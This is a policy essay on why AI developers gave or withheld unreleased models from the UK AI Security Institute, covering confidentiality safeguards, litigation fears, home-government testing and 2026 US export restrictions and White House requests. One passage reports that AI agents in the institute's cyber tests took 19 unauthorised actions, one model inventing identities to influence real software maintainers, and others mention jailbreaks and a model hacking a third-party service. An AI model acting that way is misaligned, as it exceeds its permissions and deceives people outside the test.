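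**Cryptographic methods.** With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can prove a statement about its model, such as its score on a test, without revealing the weights. These proofs take a lot of computation for large models, and the published proposals let the developer see the whole test, so they protect the developer but not the tester. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. The developer loads the model, the tester loads the questions, and only the agreed result comes out. In principle this protects both sides, but the demonstration Bucknall and colleagues discuss could run only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions), and it showed the tester the model's architecture. Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that enclaves still required everyone to be online at the same time, and thought such tools needed to become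 more efficient before anyone could rely on them at scale. It would therefore be unfair to blame a developer for not using them in 2024.

Bucknall and colleagues also suggest a neutral intermediary who can see both sides' secrets and tell each only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the company would lose some control over the test, and the two sides would have to find someone they both trust.

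**Rules for handling information.** The most ordinary protections are also the easiest to adopt. The company can give a tester an account that expires automatically and opens only what the test requires. It can also redact documents, encrypt the files it sends and require the tester to destroy them afterwards. A contract can require prompt notice of any breach. RUSI assigns most of the technical measures to the developer and most of the procedures and contract terms to both sides. These rules would limit accidental leaks and make deliberate ones easier to trace, but testers would still remember what engineers told them in meetings.

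The main drawback of these safeguards is the staff time they take. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may have no employees with experience of such safeguards, or that those employees may be busy. They propose standard terms to shorten negotiations, and one employee to coordinate each test. They conclude that companies can probably manage both the security risk and the strain on staff, though the evidence for this comes mainly from practice in other industries.

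Concerns about secrets and legal risk are easiest to address when testers request limited access. Hosted access and ordinary confidentiality rules existed in 2023 and covered most of what UK AISI was requesting by the end of that year. For weights and training data, the available safeguards are either inconvenient, like secure rooms, or unfinished, like enclaves. The case for withholding weights therefore also applies to training data.

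### Whether test results could end up in court

A developer may also worry that a government test will create evidence against it. Suppose UK AISI tells a company a week before launch that its model gives useful help with a certain kind of attack. The company launches anyway, somebody uses the model for such an attack, and the victims sue. If their lawyers obtain the institute's report, they can show that a government had described the danger in writing, and no longer have to argue that the company should have foreseen it. Claimants against AI companies often struggle to obtain evidence early on, so the report could be very useful to them.

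A technology company's internal research has already been used against it in court. Meta lost two American cases in one week over harm to young users of its platforms, after jurors had seen its emails, presentations and research findings, according to The National CIO Review's *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure*. The article suggests that such cases may push companies to limit what they study, write down or share. Lawyers also read official work on AI safety with lawsuits in mind. Hogan Lovells' *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the report of the same name, a general international survey of AI risks, as a "litigation risk map". Neither example involves a government testing a company's unreleased model.

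The legal argument for refusing a test is also weaker than it seems. Developers' own tests for dangerous abilities produce documents too. A court can consider what a company should have known as well as what it knew, so avoiding a test is not a sure defence. A company that was warned, fixed the fault and kept a record has evidence that it took care. Such evidence could be useful because AI developers' practices are often "highly opaque", according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), and outsiders otherwise rely largely on the companies or on evaluators under contract to them. The company most at risk is one that ignores a serious warning and launches anyway, and protecting that company is a poor reason to forgo testing.

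Freedom-of-information law is a smaller risk. UK AISI is part of a government department, so members of the public can ask it for documents. British law exempts information that companies supply in confidence. It also lets officials withhold material to protect commercial interests or national security, although they must weigh the public interest in releasing it. American law has a similar exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information. An official or a judge might still disagree with the company about what is exempt. In practice, UK AISI has leaned towards secrecy. TIME reported that it often does not publish its results or what developers did about them, citing security and intellectual property.

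Contracts and data law can restrict what a developer may share. It may have promised secrecy to a company that supplied training data, or it may hold personal information about its users. Bucknall and colleagues note that even a private transfer of such data could face objections under European data protection law. They also suggest that a developer may keep its datasets hidden to make copyright claims harder to prove. These concerns apply to training data and would not stop a tester from querying a model. American export-control law is a separate constraint that could affect the model itself. A confidentiality agreement with the government protects the developer, though a company would probably hesitate to sue a friendly government for breaking one.

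No developer or developer's lawyer is known to have cited fear of lawsuits as a reason for keeping a model from government testers. Commentators infer the motive from cases like Meta's. The lack of such statements doesn't rule it out, since opponents could use a company's admission that it avoided tests for fear of the results. Companies' conduct is better evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed UK AISI's pre-release tests in the documents they published with o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how both companies reported in October 2025 on their work with the British and American institutes to strengthen their safeguards. A company that wanted no record of what a government had told it would probably not publicize these exchanges. Legal caution more likely affects what the access agreements cover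 and how testers word their findings than whether a test takes place.

### The record on leaks

Outsiders have leaked AI companies' secrets before. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including the weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. A contractor working for Anthropic left a folder open online that listed websites to use in training its models. RUSI cites both cases, along with an American prosecution of a former Google employee for stealing trade secrets. These cases give developers reason to be careful with both outsiders and insiders. None of RUSI's examples involves a government testing institute, but its report does not focus on such institutes, so this is only weak evidence that the institutes would keep secrets safe.

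The closest thing to a security failure at UK AISI became public in August 2026. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that AI agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took 19 unauthorised actions during the institute's own cyber tests. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' cyber safeguards. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence real people who maintain open-source software. UK AISI reported that the attempts failed, that it found no resulting harm, and that no model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The incident does not appear to have exposed any company's secrets, but it gives developers a legitimate reason to ask who would be responsible if a tester's experiment hurt somebody.

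If no government institute has leaked a developer's secrets, that supports hosted access more than handing over weights. UK AISI has run many tests, which gave it many chances to leak details of a launch or a weakness. But as far as is publicly known, the big developers have never given it their weights, so we can't tell from its record how well it would guard them. Some leaks might also have gone unreported. RUSI notes that companies and testers disclose few incidents of this kind, and a developer that traced a small leak to the institute might prefer to complain in private.

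Concern about secrecy also explains the most recent refusal poorly. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI but gave it to comparable American organisations, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that the institute had been allowed to test Mythos 5, which Anthropic had also restricted to selected American organisations. If fear of leaks was the reason, something must have changed between the two models. That change could be the unauthorised actions in the institute's cyber tests, but Anthropic has not publicly blamed them, and EDRM also describes failures in tests that a private company ran for developers. The more obvious difference between the institute and the testers who received Mythos 5.1 is nationality.

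## The view that testing by the home government is enough

Nationality had been part of the dispute since April 2024. That month Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, commented for a Politico report on the models withheld from UK AISI. He said that AI companies could not be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction" and that Meta's "principal relationship" was with the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI.

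Clegg complained about the number of governments that might want to test a model, and he also described Meta's own conduct. His complaint could be sound even if Meta had behaved badly, but his description of Meta's conduct is easier to check, because a company that prefers its home government's testers should be giving them its models.

### The case for a single tester

Every extra tester takes up a developer's time, and even UK AISI's light tests could last two weeks. In the podcast *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025), Knight, a former senior policy adviser at the American institute, counted ten government-backed institutes and similar offices around the world. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes, according to CEPA. If ten institutes each took two weeks, one after another, a finished model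 would wait 20 weeks. Testing in parallel would shorten the wait, but the same few engineers would then have to answer ten sets of questions at once.

Different institutes may also want different things. Knight said that the American institute first concentrated on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and models that help to develop other models in harmful ways. The institutes she had visited in Japan, South Korea and Singapore shared the interest in national security but also looked at biases and harms specific to their own cultures. Their legal roles differ as well. The EU's AI Office is a regulator, and a South Korean law taking effect in 2026 was to make that country's institute responsible for evaluating models. CEPA warned that companies could face "a patchwork of overlapping evaluation regimes" if every government developed its own standards. (The author holds a Google-sponsored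 policy fellowship, and Google is one of the companies that would face the patchwork.)

Each additional institute also means that more people know about an unreleased model. Suppose, for illustration, that each institute has a 1% chance of leaking something important about a launch. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of ten institutes leaks is almost 10%. If a company is going to trust only one government, its own is the natural choice, because that government's courts can punish a leak and its legislators can question the officials responsible. The Bletchley statement and the Seoul commitments also leaned towards home governments.

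A developer could add that giving a second government access makes it hard to refuse a third. An American company that has given Britain a model needs a reason to refuse France or Japan, and it would be awkward to tell an ally that the company trusts Britain more. The companies resisted handing over weights in 2023 because of the same worry about other governments.

These arguments work better as a warning about the future than as an explanation of what Meta did in April 2024. The dispute was about one foreign institute, in a country with close intelligence ties to the United States. Meta could have let UK AISI test a model and said publicly that it would not do the same for everyone. Clegg's point would have been much stronger if several governments had been asking for long tests of the same model.

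### What a second institute adds

The usual reply is that institutes differ in expertise and capacity, so the home government's institute may not be the best one to test a model. In April 2024 Britain had the advantage, because UK AISI had already begun testing models. Knight recalled that the American government announced its institute in November 2023, established it in February 2024 and was slow to get it going. The American institute had not yet signed an access agreement with any developer when Clegg called it Meta's principal relationship. Meta was directing the British testers towards an institute that was probably not ready to test models.

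A second test can also be useful when both institutes are good. The search for ways around a model's safeguards has no natural end, and another team with different specialists will usually try some things the first did not. CEPA reports that UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before release. OpenAI's agreement with CAISI, the American institute, was by then about a year old. CEPA does not say whether CAISI had already found the same flaws, in which case the British test added less than it seems to have.

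The value of a second test probably depends on the danger. Instructions for making a pathogen are dangerous in every country, so Britain can learn much of what it needs to know from a thorough American test of that risk. An American institute may not examine a model's behaviour in Korean or Swahili, or its effect on another country's election. But testing for most of these local harms can wait until the model is on sale, when anyone can test it. The home-government argument is therefore strongest for the same extreme risks that UK AISI wanted to test for before release, provided that the home government tests well and tells its allies what it found.

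Other governments have reason to doubt that testing by the home government is enough. According to CEPA, governments around the world do not want to rely on the companies' own claims or on classified assessments by the American government. A minister who has to decide whether to warn hospitals or banks about a new model needs to know what the testers tried and which systems are at risk, not just that another country has tested the model and is satisfied.

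### Whether the institutes share models and results

Clegg spoke only weeks after the two governments had agreed on a way to do some of this, in a memorandum of understanding (a statement of what each side intends) signed on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, explore staff exchanges, and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They also intended to share information "across the breadth of their activities", in line with contracts and with national laws and regulations.

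Given the mention of contracts, a developer could presumably use its access agreement to allow the American institute to pass information to London, or to stop it from doing so. A company that objected to duplicate testing but not to Britain knowing the results could therefore have said so in its contract.

It is less clear whether the institutes also agreed to share access to models. The government's summary does not mention it, and the one joint test it promises is on a publicly available model. But the UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* says that the two bodies would "share model access". The UK government's press release (2024) fell between the two and promised that the countries would exchange "vital information about the capabilities and risks" of AI models. The summary may have left something out, or the institute may have been describing joint tests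 loosely. The difference matters less in practice than the wording suggests, because neither institute can give the other access to a hosted model unless the developer opens another account.

The institutes did cooperate on unreleased models that year. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said that UK AISI had shared its test results with the American institute under the memorandum. In August the American institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on possible safety improvements, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Team With US Government on Safe AI Testing*. The two institutes then ran joint tests. A developer dealing with both could expect them to divide some of the work and share results, which reduces the burden that Clegg had complained about.

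The memorandum also suggests a fairer version of Clegg's position. Meta could have offered its next model to the American institute alone and allowed it to send the results to London. Britain would have had some of the information it wanted, and Meta would have dealt with only one tester. He proposed nothing like this in the remarks Politico quoted.

Test results are harder to share when the testing is classified, as some American testing now is. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up UK AISI, told CEPA that its partnership with the American government was "very robust" because Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Members have channels for exchanging secrets that Japan or Kenya may lack, but each government decides what to send through them. The reports of September 2026 that the White House wanted new American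 models tested at home first suggest that Britain cannot count on getting the model or the results in time for a launch.

### Whether developers get anything back

Reciprocity can also mean that a developer receives something useful in return for access. A company that gives a government two weeks with its model and then hears nothing has gone to some trouble for no benefit, and may reasonably prefer to limit the number of testers. Clegg did not make this complaint in the quoted remarks, and Raconteur attributed a different objection to OpenAI and Anthropic, which was that the two institutes used different tests.

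In principle, both institutes send their findings back to developers. Knight said the American agreements were meant to help developers identify risks before release, and the GPT-5 repairs show that a company can use a detailed British report to fix faults. A developer benefits most from findings that name the prompt or method that worked, because its engineers can then reproduce the fault, and least from a general verdict. Classified testing could make findings more general, because engineers without a security clearance may not be allowed to see how the testers reached a result.

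Meta had more to gain from early findings than its rivals did, because it published the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. OpenAI can repair a hosted model soon after someone finds a fault, and every customer then gets the repaired version. Meta could release a corrected Llama but could not recall the copies people had already downloaded, so it could keep a dangerous fault out of circulation only if it learned of the fault before publication. This makes it harder to explain Meta's reluctance as a judgement that the tests would not be useful, although a company whose business plan depended on publishing the weights may also have had the most to lose from a bad result.

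### Who gave the American institute access

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first companies to sign with the American institute, on 29 August 2024. NIST, the government standards agency that houses the institute, called the agreements "first-of-their-kind" in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. They gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, but they were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

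Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed about 20 months later, on 5 May 2026. The table compares the American agreements with what is known about each company's dealings with UK AISI.

| Company | Earliest known test or agreement with UK AISI | Agreement with the American institute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1, tested before its release in 2024 | August 2024 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested before its release in June 2024 | August 2024 |
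| Google DeepMind | Gemini Ultra, in testing by February 2024 | May 2026 |
| Microsoft | Agreement announced in May 2026 | May 2026 |
| xAI | Not on CEPA's 2026 list of companies with agreements | May 2026 |
| Meta | Not on CEPA's 2026 list of companies with agreements | No signing reported |

Anthropic, an American company, let UK AISI test a model two months before it signed with the American institute, the reverse of what a preference for the home tester would predict. This was probably because UK AISI was ready sooner. Like Meta that spring, Anthropic had a young institute at home and a working one abroad.

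Google DeepMind is harder to classify because it is a London laboratory owned by a Californian company. If its home is Britain, its early work with UK AISI fits Clegg's principle well. If its home is the United States, it gave a foreign government access to its models for more than two years before signing an agreement with its own. Both governments could claim to be its home government under the Bletchley wording, which refers to models developed within a country.

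Microsoft had the clearest opportunity to work only with its home government's tester, but it chose the British one as well. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported that the company announced a similar agreement with UK AISI at the same time as its American one. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said testing helps a company check that its systems work as intended and stay ahead of criminal misuse. She was promoting her employer's agreements, but the British agreement would have been unnecessary if Microsoft had thought American testing was enough.

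Sources disagree on whether Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI already had agreements when they signed new ones in May 2026. NIST wrote in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the new agreements built on "previously announced partnerships", which the parties had renegotiated. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* took this to mean that the three companies already had voluntary agreements. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, it was OpenAI and Anthropic that had renegotiated. The Tom's Hardware account fits the 2024 announcements better. Any of the three companies may still have worked with the institute less formally before 2026, so the date of an agreement shows only roughly when access began.

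NIST gave no reason for the gap between the two rounds of signings. One possible reason is that the institute looked like an unreliable partner. When the Trump administration renamed it in 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as a move away from regulation imposed under the guise of national security. The institute also had no permanent basis in law. Tom's Hardware reported that the administration had pushed out a new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, amid White House concern about his ties to Anthropic. A company could sensibly wait to see whether the institute would survive before sending it unreleased models. But OpenAI and Anthropic kept their agreements through the same period, so the upheaval did not prevent access.

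Political pressure better explains the timing of the second round, since voluntary testing looks more attractive to a developer when the alternative is a legal requirement. The companies signed one day after reports that the White House, prompted by Anthropic's Mythos, was considering a mandatory review of models before release. They could not have negotiated three such agreements in a day, so they had probably been talking to CAISI for some time, and may have known what the White House was considering.

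### The terms of May 2026

The agreements cover testing before release, assessment afterwards, and joint research. NIST says developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part in the tests, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies, collects their feedback. The agreements also support testing in classified environments.

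Classified testing gives the home government an advantage. British testers have had to use harmless substitutes for secret subjects, but an American tester working in a classified environment can ask a model directly about a secret weapon design and compare the answer with the truth. Developers are more likely to make that arrangement with their own government than with a foreign one, and American law would limit what they could do with a foreign one. For nuclear weapons, there is a good case for the developer's home government testing first. This does not explain a refusal to let UK AISI run the unclassified tests it was asking to run.

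CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the announcement, a substantial record that included some advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST's total also includes assessments made after release, so it isn't a count of the models that American companies submitted before launch. It may also include CAISI's evaluations of models that nobody submitted, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

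Industry groups welcomed the agreements. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, told Nextgov/FCW that the federal government should lead the evaluation of advanced models because national security was at stake. He probably meant that it should lead instead of the American states, since he added that a strong CAISI could help international collaboration. In August 2026 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to put the Commerce Department's specialists at the centre of any cybersecurity testing, and pointed to China's more centralised approach, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). A developer can want one American agency in charge and still work with a British one, as OpenAI had done for nearly two years.

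### Where Meta stands

By June 2026 Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement to share its models with the federal government, according to a New York Times report of 23 June that Singh summarised for Reuters. Officials had been emailing Meta to press it to submit its models for voluntary review, according to four people familiar with the confidential request. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* that Meta had not confirmed what the emails contained. But the company effectively confirmed that it had not signed when it told Reuters, "While we are working through the details, we hope to sign the agreement soon."

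This was 26 months after Clegg had described the American institute as Meta's principal relationship. In that time Meta had released new models, including Muse Spark in April 2026. Meta kept Muse Spark proprietary (Quartz, 2026), so for that model it cannot use the excuse that a government can examine the published weights along with everyone else.

The only reason Meta is known to have given for the delay at home is that it was "working through the details". That could explain a few weeks, since classified testing and model versions without safeguards raise questions that a company's lawyers would want to settle, and the other three companies had signed only seven weeks earlier. It cannot explain the whole period since August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic settled their first agreements. Meta was also not waiting for the government to limit its demands. Quartz reported that the executive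 order of 2 June created no licensing requirement and gave officials at most 30 days with a model before its release to trusted partners.

A general reluctance to submit models to governments explains Meta's position better than a preference for American testing, which was at most a secondary reason. On the public record, Meta gave neither institute an agreed route to its unreleased models. Clegg used the phrase "principal relationship" to explain why British testing was unnecessary, but he may have meant only that Meta talked regularly to American officials about standards or policy, which would not replace a test. Meta may have intended in 2024 to go further, and there could also have been informal tests that neither side announced.

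Meta's position changed somewhat on 4 August, when it was among the companies that met officials at the White House and accepted a new voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, Fortune (2026) reported. The government was still keeping the framework secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much access Meta agreed to give, or whether the framework replaces the agreement Meta had hoped to sign with CAISI. A White House official said the tests measure models' hacking abilities, which is narrower than CAISI's work. The framework would also exempt models with published weights, including Llama, according to Samaa TV's *Meta says AI model hacked third-party service during evaluation*, which cited Reuters.

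Meta released two more models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, in mid-October 2026. No report of a signed agreement between Meta and CAISI had appeared by then. In its assessment, Meta could not rule out that the models would reach its high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026). Meta judged the risk with safeguards to be moderate or lower. A government tester could check that judgement by trying to get past the safeguards, but not by testing only the models' hacking ability.

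## The view that Washington's restrictions left developers little choice

Meta decided for itself how much to show government testers. OpenAI and Anthropic had less freedom in 2026, as the American government began to control who abroad could use their newest models. In June it used export-control law to block foreigners from using two Anthropic models. In September journalists reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them.

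Unlike the other reasons for withholding a model, this one lets the developer say that its government made the final decision. OpenAI and Anthropic are Californian companies and have to obey American law, whatever they agreed with a British prime minister. Even where no law forbids sharing, a company that ignores a White House request may then receive an order, which could cut off its paying customers as well as the testers. If the American government did make the decision, Britain's dispute is with it rather than with the companies.

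This defence is very strong for 18 days in June. It is weaker for Mythos 5.1, the Anthropic model that UK AISI did not get to test in September. No order is known to have covered that model, and nobody has shown that the request came before Anthropic's decision.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and was meant for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Anthropic said it would supply Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, its programme for selected partners, "in collaboration with the US government".

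Three days later, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not practically screen its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for every customer.

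The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the demonstration it had seen uncovered only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. According to 9to5Mac, an administration official similarly told Axios that the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Axios also reported that the administration had earlier tried and failed to stop the release.

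American export law covers software and technology as well as goods, and an export does not have to cross a border. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law can treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's country. A hosted model never leaves the developer's computers, but the directive suspended access itself, which left little room to argue about whether using the model counts as exporting it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for customers, warned that companies might also have to block API calls and any internal tool that passed requests to the two models.

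The ban on access by foreign nationals ruled out every ordinary form of access for UK AISI. An API account used from London would give foreign nationals access, and so would a supervised visit to Anthropic's offices. Arrangements that address a developer's worries about secrecy therefore do not satisfy a ban based on nationality. Legal access required a government licence, which Axios reported would be necessary even for some transfers within the United States. Companies that break export-control law risk heavy fines, and staff who break it wilfully can go to prison. A developer that refused access under such an order would have a substantive reason by any definition.

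Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model on national security grounds. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 on 26 June to a select group of American companies and agencies. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the directive in a letter to the company, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day.

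Anthropic's conduct in those weeks is easy to defend, because it complied with a legal order despite serious harm to itself and objected publicly the same evening. But the order does not explain any known failure to give UK AISI a model before release. Anthropic said in its statement that the institute had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. The order may have interrupted British testing after the launch, but it named only two models, and the model Anthropic withheld in September was not one of them.

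### What Anthropic said about Mythos 5.1

On 1 September Anthropic released two more models, Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the announcement as saying that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Anthropic added that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government to expand access" to more partners in the US and abroad "as quickly as possible".

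Anthropic said in its announcement who had the model, but not why. The company has to coordinate with officials before it can add foreign partners, so those officials presumably have some say in the decision. But Anthropic did not write that the government had told it to exclude anyone, and it did not mention UK AISI. When reporters later asked about the institute, the company declined to comment or did not reply.

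According to TNW, the Financial Times reported that British officials feared American AI companies were becoming more protectionist and Anthropic was aligning itself with the Trump administration. Anthropic had not explained its decision to these officials, so their view shows little more than how the exclusion looked from London. Only one of the American testers that did get access is on record. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models cites tests by METR.

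The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, gave the strongest confirmation in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. According to ITPro, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the time of the release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that the institute was "in daily conversation with industry partners, including Anthropic", and had long-standing arrangements to test models from the major developers.

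De Zoete's letter shows that UK AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 at its release. It also suggests that Anthropic had not singled the institute out. But he was repeating what Anthropic had said, and in the quoted passages he doesn't say why the institute lacked the model or whether it had asked for it beforehand. According to several news reports, Anthropic "declined" to submit it. That may be right, but the word implies a request and a refusal, and nobody has described either.

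Some of the coverage also overstated how new it was to withhold a model from UK AISI. According to TNW, the Financial Times called Mythos 5.1 the first major model that a developer had kept from the institute before launch. Jones (2026) wrote in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before. Yet Anthropic had released Claude 3 in March 2024 without a British test, and Google gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it in March 2025. Mythos 5.1 does seem to be the first model that a developer kept from the institute while saying publicly that only American organisations could have it.

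The restriction still left British testers some access, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, and Anthropic was selling Fable 5.1 in many countries, including the United Arab Emirates, as tbreak (2026) reported. From 1 September, a British tester could use Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on, like any other customer. The institute could not start testing before the launch, and it could not get the version with looser safeguards, which it would need to measure what the model can do in a cyberattack. Because the underlying model was already on sale abroad, any security reason for excluding the institute must concern the safeguards.

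### The difference between a request and an order

The US-first request became public on 24 September, in a Politico report that traced it to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment and the White House did not reply. The evidence is good by the standards of this subject because officials of both governments spoke about the request, but all of them were anonymous. Nobody has published the request itself, so its date and exact terms are unknown.

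A request of this kind does not make sharing unlawful. The June directive rested on export-control powers, named the models it covered and went to the company in writing, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic could have declined the September request without breaking any known law. But a request is harder to resist than an order in one respect, because a company can ask a judge to strike down an order, and it is much less clear what a judge could do about a phone call from the White House. Anthropic had already taken the Pentagon to court that year for labelling it a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026), a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon could not enforce its directive and found that the government's measures appeared designed to punish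 the company.

Both companies had reason to take such a call seriously. Anthropic had lost two products in one afternoon in June, a week after another presidential directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Chatham House noted that OpenAI had initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly also at the government's request. A company in that position could reasonably conclude that if it refused a request, the government would issue a worse order. "Little choice" therefore fairly describes its commercial position, even though it was legally free to refuse.

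Government pressure did not stop Anthropic from publishing its objections to the June order within hours, while the order was in force and the government could still have made things worse. In September it made no comparable public statement. Perhaps officials had asked it to keep the request confidential, or it wanted to avoid another public fight. It may also have had little objection to the restriction. Its silence does not show which explanation is right, but it makes it harder to accept the most sympathetic one, that the company gave in reluctantly.

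The two companies may also have agreed to some version of the rule when they accepted the White House's secret testing framework in August. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that organisations from the left and the right wrote a joint letter asking for the framework's publication and warning of "a loss of public trust". If the framework requires American testers to go first, the companies were keeping a promise they had chosen to make, and they should have explained it to Britain at the time. If it doesn't cover foreign testers, the September request was an extra demand.

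### Whether the request explains Mythos 5.1

Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request so far, and gave Mythos 5.1 as the example. The dates make this less certain, because Anthropic released the model on 1 September, more than three weeks before the request became public. No report says that officials made the request before Anthropic decided who would get the model.

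Accounts differ on whether the policy was new. A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to go first "because they're American companies", and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the rule was probably in place by 1 September. Bloomberg, however, called the request a change of American policy. Officials often describe a new demand as an old practice because that sounds less hostile to an ally. But a reporter in London may also see a change when an existing private understanding becomes public.

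The official's claim also has to be consistent with the testing of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in the same week as Mythos 5.1. UK AISI tested Astra before its public release, as de Zoete told the committee, so American policy did not keep every new frontier model from British testers until launch.

| Model | Release in 2026 | American restriction | UK AISI test before release |
|---|---|---|---|
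| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Export directive three days later | Yes, at least of Fable 5's safeguards |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No known order; date of the request unknown | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | No known order; date of the request unknown | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Request, reported two days later | Not known |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Request withdrawn in October | Yes, according to OpenAI |
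| Mythos 5.2 | By 21 November | Request withdrawn in October | Not known |

The official's statement could be consistent with the Astra test if American testers went first. The official described the American government reviewing a model before partners may have it. OpenAI could have given Astra to American testers early, waited for them to finish, and then given it to UK AISI with some time left before the launch. The reports do not say when each government received Astra, so this remains a possibility.

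Testing in sequence can exclude the second tester even if nobody intends it. The June executive order allows American officials up to 30 days, and UK AISI's standard tests take up to two weeks. If both test at the same time, a company can satisfy them in about a month, but if UK AISI has to wait for the Americans, the company may need six weeks. A company unwilling to delay its launch by the extra two weeks would leave UK AISI unable to test the model before release. The White House and the company's launch schedule would then each be partly responsible.

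Even so, the order of testing is a weaker explanation for Mythos 5.1 than for Astra. American organisations were already using Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, so the American review had presumably finished by then. Anthropic could have opened an account for UK AISI that day, but it was still coordinating with the US government about foreign partners.

The policy's purpose may explain this, but the reports describe that purpose differently. Business Standard reported that the administration wanted to be sure American-made models were secure before sharing them, while Stan reported that it wanted to make sure "US systems are secure" first. If officials meant the models, foreign partners should be able to get them once the review ends. If they meant the computer networks of American banks and power companies, the policy was meant to give American defenders a head start in using the model to find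 and repair their own weaknesses before anyone abroad had it. That head start would continue after the release, as the restriction on Mythos 5.1 did.

Anthropic's wording gives some support to the idea that an arrangement existed before the September reports. According to Chatham House, the company said at the beginning of July, after the directive had ended, that it was coordinating with the government to widen access to Mythos 5, including to international partners. It said almost the same about Mythos 5.1 two months later. The list of approved users in late June had also been entirely American. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic and the government reached an informal understanding about the Mythos models over the summer, and that the request reported in September either extended it to OpenAI or made it more general. This would explain why UK AISI got access to Astra but not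 Mythos 5.1. The explanation is an inference from public wording and timing, and neither Anthropic nor any named official has confirmed it.

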